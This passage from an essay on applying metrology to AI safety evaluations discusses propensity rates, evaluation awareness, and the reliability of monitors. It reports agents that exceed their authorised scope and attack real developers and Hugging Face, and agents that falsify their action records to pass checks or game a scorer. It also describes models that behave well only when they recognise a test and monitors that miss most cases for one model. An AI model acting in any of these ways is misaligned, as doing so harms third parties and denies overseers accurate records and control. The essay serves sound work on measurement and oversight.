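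A real comparison would give a better check. Suppose five laboratories test the same model on the same 500 questions, under one protocol, and report 78%, 80%, 81%, 84% and 87%. The average is 82%, and the standard deviation between laboratories is 3.5 points. Suppose that repeat runs within any one laboratory vary by only 1 point. Metrologists separate the two sources with

$$s_R^2 = s_r^2 + s_L^2,$$

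where $s_r$ is the variation within a laboratory, $s_L$ the variation between laboratories and $s_R$ the total. Here $s_L$ is about 3.4 points. A laboratory working alone would have reported its result as ±2 points, when ±7 would be closer to the truth. The questions are the same for everyone, so none of this comes from sampling them. The laboratories would then have to look for the cause, perhaps in the serving software or in a judge that one of them had updated.

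Models with public weights suit this kind of exercise because every laboratory can test an identical copy. The network has already used such models, but it would still need several laboratories to run the complete test independently and publish their results side by side.

A later exercise came closer to this. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), by the Singaporean and Korean institutes, tested whether agents accidentally leak sensitive information during 12 routine office and web tasks, using two separate implementations. Two implementations are too few to estimate the variation between laboratories with any confidence, but they can reveal a result that depends on one team's code.

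LNE has run a similar comparison for battery recycling. In a European project, it gave laboratories a method for measuring metals in "black mass", the powder left from shredded lithium batteries, and collected their results along with details of how they had prepared samples and calibrated instruments. In 2025 it completed a certified reference material, which any laboratory can measure to check its method. A fixed open-weight model with a fixed test could serve the same purpose for AI laboratories. Once several laboratories had agreed on the model's score and its uncertainty, a new laboratory could run the test and check whether its result matched within that uncertainty. A match would show that the laboratory runs the test correctly, but not that the test measures reasoning or safety.

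## Measuring what a model tends to do

A reference model with an agreed score would help laboratories check their equipment for capability tests. It would help less with measuring propensities, meaning what a model tends to do whether or not anyone asked for it. In a capability test, laboratories want the model's best score, but no test setting gives a single correct score for a propensity. A model may break a rule in half of its runs under one set of instructions and almost never under another, and both results are correct. The most serious behaviour may also be too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

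### A rate under a fixed protocol

A laboratory can still measure a propensity as a rate if it fixes the protocol. AISI did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, used a language model to write 100 scenarios. In each one, the model under test faces a difficult hacking challenge with a list of permitted targets. It starts with notes on earlier attempts, all of which failed. It seems to have internet access, but other language models, mainly Anthropic's Opus 5, produce every response it receives, so it can't reach anything real. AISI ran each scenario five times, with up to 200 turns per run, and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity.

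AISI counted how often a model attacked software developers who had nothing to do with the challenge. The most severe stage was an attempt to get harmful code into an outsider's project. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra reached this stage in 29.2% of runs and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

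Five runs of 100 scenarios make 500 runs per model. If those runs were independent, the 29.2% would have a 95% interval of about ±4 points. But runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, as words from the same speaker do, and in the worst case the interval would widen to about ±9 points. Astra's rate is well above Sol's with either interval.

But the measured rate depends on the protocol as much as on the model. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it attacked outsiders in 26 of 50 runs (52%). AISI then added one line to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The rate fell to 4 of 49 runs (8%). Which rate is relevant to a company depends on whether it always includes such a line in its instructions.

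The harness's automatic replies had a less obvious influence. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs. The harness always replied that it should proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. A harness that answered "no" would probably have produced a lower rate for Astra, but it would have made no difference to Sol, which never asked.

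Skill affects the rate too. Some runs ended with the model stuck at an earlier stage of the attack, so the 29.2% would probably have been higher with a larger budget. For the same reason, part of the gap between Astra and Sol may reflect Astra's greater ability to complete the attack. A weaker model could be just as willing and still score 0%. The laboratory can reduce this problem by also reporting results for the earlier stages, as AISI did, but this can't fully separate willingness from skill.

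AISI also designed the scenarios to bring out the behaviour, so the 29.2% doesn't estimate how often Astra would do this in ordinary use.

### Tests that rank two models in opposite orders

OpenAI's own tests rank the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The first two rows below come from *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, and the third comes from *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post on the blog of the security company Socket.

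| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a planted temptation in a hacking benchmark | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| OpenAI: serious flags per task in simulated coding work | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| AISI: simulated hacking challenges | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The LessWrong post argues that OpenAI trained away particular failures without fixing the tendency behind them. That would explain why the failure rate fell to zero in some tests but only by a factor of two or three in realistic work. This is plausible, though differences in skill and in the instructions could explain some of the pattern. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

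A laboratory that reported only "tendency to exceed authorised scope" could justify either ranking. Desai and colleagues found the same problem with bias tests, and the remedy is the same. The report has to name the action, the instructions, the tools and the kind of task, because the four tests may not all measure the same tendency.

### No events in 300 runs

Suppose a laboratory runs a model 300 times and sees no serious violation. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that would produce 300 clean runs 5% of the time:

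$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%.$$

At a rate of 1%, a million uses would produce about 10,000 violations. If a test finds no violations, the upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Establishing a limit of one in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 runs without a violation. At a hypothetical price of $10 per run, that would cost $3 million, and the laboratory would have to pay again to test the next version of the model.

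OpenAI's simulated coding work covered 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or about one per 1,600 tasks. The flagged behaviour included using a credential it had extracted to read workplace messages, and changing a script to get around a safeguard. A laboratory that had tried only 300 of those tasks would have had an 83% chance of seeing no flagged behaviour. At the same rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags.

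The calculation for 300 runs assumes that they are independent and that they resemble real use. Suppose a model misbehaves half the time in one setting out of every thousand and never in the others. Its overall rate is 0.05%, or 500 violations per million uses. A laboratory that tries 300 different settings once each has about a 14% chance of seeing a violation. One that tries ten settings 30 times each has only about a 1% chance, because it will almost certainly miss the settings where the model misbehaves. If neither laboratory sees a violation, both will report the same result of 300 clean runs, even though the first test was more likely to find one.

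Metrologists can help decide what to sample, since that is part of designing any measurement. But they can't supply a list of the settings in which a new model might misbehave.

### AISI's 122 runs on the live internet

In July 2026, AISI found serious misbehaviour in a test it had designed for another purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the models real internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but in the worst case a volunteer's vigilance stopped the attack.

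Ten in 122 is 8.2%, but this rate describes none of the seven models. Of the 19 separate actions that AISI catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other two came from a single run of Sol. The breakdown by model is therefore:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

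If 100 of AISI's 122 runs had used Mythos 5, the pooled rate would have been about 17% without any change in how the models behave. The 0% rate for the other models is also weak evidence, because they had an average of only nine runs each. A model that misbehaves 28% of the time would have no incidents in a set of nine runs about once in 20 tries.

Even the 21% for Mythos 5 is less reliable than it looks, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the actions arose mainly from one sustained line of activity, so nine runs may represent fewer than nine independent decisions to break the rules.

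In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. OpenAI points out that the prompt named several systems as out of scope but didn't say how the agents could use the internet. These criticisms of the set-up are fair, but they don't explain why Mythos 5 went out of bounds so much more often than Sol, which had the same internet access and also ran without classifiers.

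AISI has produced three different rates for Sol, all of which could be accurate. The rate was 3% in the live runs and 6.3% in the later simulation. In a wider set of hacking tests, AISI found that Sol attempted to cheat 12.6% of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counts any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to reach the goal as cheating, which is much broader than attacking a stranger's software.

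### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is taking a test, is now common enough to affect results. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that signs of it had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), AISI's follow-up to its July incident, gives some evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour. The researchers started from the record of the most serious run. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers edited that summary, for instance by adding evidence that the person on the other end was real, and let a model continue from the edited version in a simulation. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would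 harm anyone.

The team found that models which reason about being tested for good conduct generally don't attack. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked, and the team thinks this may be partly because it recognised that kind of test more often. A model that recognises a test may therefore look safer in the laboratory than it is elsewhere.

Awareness can also have the opposite effect. A model that concludes its surroundings are fake has less reason to hold back, because nobody can get hurt. Souly and colleagues believe this may have driven some of Astra's attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of the experiment with the edited summaries because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

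But Mythos 5 reasoned poorly about this. It often claimed that the person it was attacking was simulated, for reasons that would apply equally to a real programmer who uses AI tools. After about four edits to the summary, it usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run the team observed, even after 16 edits. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The claim that nobody was real may have been more an excuse than a reason, so a laboratory can't simply discard every run in which it appears.

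The same experiment is evidence against measuring propensities with a questionnaire. Six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in three models.

The test changes the behavior it measures, as a voltmeter changes the voltage in a circuit. An engineer can calculate the voltmeter's effect, but with a language model, evaluators may not know even the direction of the error.

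Suppose a model mentions being tested in 40% of its runs and misbehaves in 5% of those. In the other 60%, it misbehaves 20% of the time. The overall rate is

$$0.4 \times 5\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 14\%.$$

The 20% rate may not be the rate for a model that doesn't know it is in a test, because the model may recognise a test without saying so. If it did this in another 20% of runs, and behaved as well in those as in the runs where it mentioned the test, the rate in the remaining 40% would have to be 27.5% to produce the same results. The model may also be more likely to recognise the crudest scenarios, in which case the runs where it recognises the test differ from the others in other ways too. OpenAI's system card now stresses that its measure of reasoning about graders and monitors covers only what the model puts into words.

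Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has called its environment a simulation, partly because some models also say this in real use. It makes sense to treat good behaviour with more suspicion, because a model that behaves well only under observation would produce the same results as one that always behaves well.

### What the Hugging Face incident revealed

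Also in July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, using several models, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but over several days many of them cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI's offices, from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

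About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A laboratory could calculate a propensity from these figures in several ways. The 700 were at most 3.5% of all the agents OpenAI launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, and about 58% of those that communicated. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. An agent's tendency to take part seems to have depended heavily on whether it had been in contact with the others, and a test that runs one agent at a time leaves out that influence quantity.

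The investigators also found agents taking risks with their own tasks to gather information that would help other agents. In an ordinary test, each run counts as a separate attempt to succeed. Some of these agents gave up their own chance of success, so their failures were weak evidence about their ability, and the runs weren't independent.

The score wouldn't have shown the motive either. Mistakes in the benchmark had made many of the agents' tasks impossible. The agents were looking for a general way to fool the automatic scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An agent that spent its whole run on this and submitted nothing would get the same score as one that tried honestly and failed.

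Some agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions to get past a check on their methods, which OpenAI hadn't in fact switched on. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these were small trials, but METR couldn't rule out subtler falsification. Metrologists worry about instrument drift, but they don't expect the object they're measuring to alter the records.

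Observation has its own weaknesses. METR's team could not run the main model involved, which was internal, so they couldn't test how often it would repeat the behaviour. According to Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI agreed the scope with the investigators and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where it notes otherwise.

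The team also had so much material that it had to use AI models to read most of it, and METR describes those models as often unreliable. The share of agents interested in tampering with their records was 20% or more under a narrow definition and around 50% under looser ones, a difference that a metrologist would call definitional uncertainty.

One of the investigators titled her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If someone who studies such risks for a living was surprised, a standards committee would probably not have put this behaviour in a protocol beforehand. Once this behaviour had been observed, AISI could write scenarios based on it and similar incidents. The resulting fixed test, the simulation with the 29.2% result, measured how often other models did something similar.

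### What a metrology institute could standardise

Evaluators have several ways to make these measurements more trustworthy, and some would suit a metrology institute better than others.

The most obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic. AISI gave its simulator tools for producing details it had been getting wrong, and let it correct a response when the tested model noticed an error. Astra still found real mistakes, as well as some that weren't there. Real internet access avoids the problem, but AISI's July runs show why an evaluator can't simply allow it without restrictions. An institute could standardise how laboratories report realism. For example, laboratories could publish every rate with the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test or a simulation, and give the rate of misbehaviour separately for runs with and without such mentions. A standard can't guarantee realism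 for long, because the next model may notice things that this one missed.

Inspecting a model's internals might reveal that it recognised a test without saying so. OpenAI's system card calls for auditing techniques that look beyond a model's written reasoning, since Astra turned out to be harder to monitor than Sol. But a laboratory would need the model's weights and a reference to calibrate against. There is no agreed set of cases in which a model is known to have silently recognised a test, so this is still a subject for research rather than standards.

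Reading transcripts is much closer to LNE's usual work, because finding known violations in them is a narrow task with correct answers. Humans can't read millions of transcripts, so evaluators use a monitor, a model that looks for violations. An institute could plant 200 verified violations among ordinary transcripts and count how many the monitor catches, just as it would test a program that looks for names in speech.

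Monitors need this kind of testing. After its models got onto the open internet during misconfigured tests, Anthropic scanned its past transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. The scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to estimate the scan's detection rate precisely. A scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

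False alarms matter just as much when events are rare. In OpenAI's coding simulation, a monitor that wrongly flagged one task in 1,000 would have produced about 54 false flags, more than the 34 flags Astra received. To show that a monitor has a lower false-alarm rate, an institute would need tens of thousands of transcripts that people had confirmed to be clean.

A certificate for a monitor would also have to name the models it covers. According to the trade publication Forkast, when evaluators told the models to evade oversight, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught less than 11% of cases for Astra and nearly all for Sol. Järviniemi and colleagues add that a model that convinces itself its targets are fake may mislead a monitor without trying to. Planted violations can represent only the kinds of failure that someone has already thought of.

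An institute could also set rules for the records. The simplest would be to store them where the agents can't reach them and to keep a documented chain from each action to the published result. A body that looks after calibration certificates is already familiar with this kind of work.

Monitoring after release has the advantage of covering many real tasks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before using it more widely inside the company, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. The institute argues for shifting the emphasis from tests before release to staged release and continuous monitoring. But monitoring may detect a serious event only once it has begun, so it can't replace testing for behaviour that would be unacceptable even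 once.

The figures would also be better if companies counted incidents in the same way. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody can turn that count into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. A metrology institute could define what counts as an incident, set levels of severity and require companies to publish the number of tasks alongside the incidents. It could then correct for violations that the monitor misses. If a monitor catches 80% of serious violations and 34 of its flags are genuine, the true number is probably about 42. The companies hold the transcripts and the task counts, so LNE would need a right to inspect both.
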